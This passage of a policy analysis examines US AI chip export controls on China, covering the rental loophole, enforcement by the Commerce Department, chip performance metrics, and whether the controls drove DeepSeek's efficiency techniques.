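Some supporters of the controls blame loopholes and poor enforcement for the controls' weaknesses. NSDPI's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), from the University of Virginia, found that DeepSeek had used gaps and delays in the rules to get the chips it needed. The paper recommended changing the scope, timing and enforcement of the controls.

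More recent evidence supports part of this view. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on GB300 servers in Thailand. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Blackwell chips. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled these chips. If DePue is right, some of the success that people credit to efficient software came from better hardware than the laboratories were supposed to have.

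ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's computing, down from more than a third in its April estimate, which used a different model. It puts their share of the computing that can train the most advanced models at about a third, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. By this reasoning, the rental rule still matters despite Huawei's progress, since domestic chips can't immediately replace those clusters.

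The effect depends on whether the Commerce Department enforces the rule. Commerce, which includes BIS, now decides who gets a licence. The announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. In TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calls this unprecedented and says it shows that Commerce resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

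The department's legal authority over rented computing is also uncertain. Fedasiuk says its own lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it had none.

Better metrics could help, but no single number can fully describe what a chip can do. TPP leaves out memory and the links between chips, and a limit that included them would be harder to design around. For rented chips, BIS could limit the total operations a customer runs in a year as well as the rate. A customer with 757 H100s could then no longer make up for a small cluster by running it longer. But data centres would have to record every customer's use, and better algorithms would still let customers do more with the same number of operations.

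### What would have happened without the controls

Many people on both sides accept that the controls encouraged Chinese laboratories to write more efficient software. NSDPI, for example, says the controls encouraged work in areas that better-funded companies had neglected. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the same laboratories without the controls.

DeepSeek was working on efficiency before the controls existed. NSDPI reports that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s in 2020. Its engineers wrote their own software to overlap communication between the chips with computation, and later reported nearly 80% of the performance of Nvidia's DGX systems at 60% of the cost. NSDPI is less reliable on V3. It says the model ran mainly on A100s, but DeepSeek's report lists H800s.

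The timing of individual techniques can partly test whether the controls caused the innovation. If they did, laboratories should have concentrated on whatever the rules had made scarce. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in direct response to the H800's slow links, which fits this well. Latent attention doesn't fit, since DeepSeek introduced it to save memory before the United States restricted HBM. FP8 doesn't fit either, because the H800 had the full arithmetic speed of an H100.

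But the controls also made chips scarce in general, which gave laboratories a reason to save every resource. With unrestricted access to H100s, DeepSeek might have trained a much larger model using simpler software. Or it might have written much the same code and used it on more chips, as American laboratories do.

Other changes coincided with the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rule, and companies everywhere began spending far more on language models. High costs gave unrestricted companies a reason to use less computing power too. Google researchers developed DiLoCo, Nvidia worked on 4-bit training, and an American researcher published Muon, all without facing the restrictions.

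The Ascend ports are probably the strongest evidence that the controls had an effect. A Chinese laboratory that could buy any number of Nvidia chips would have had little commercial reason to rewrite its kernels for slower chips. But pressure from Beijing to use domestic chips might have led to some of the same work even without the controls.
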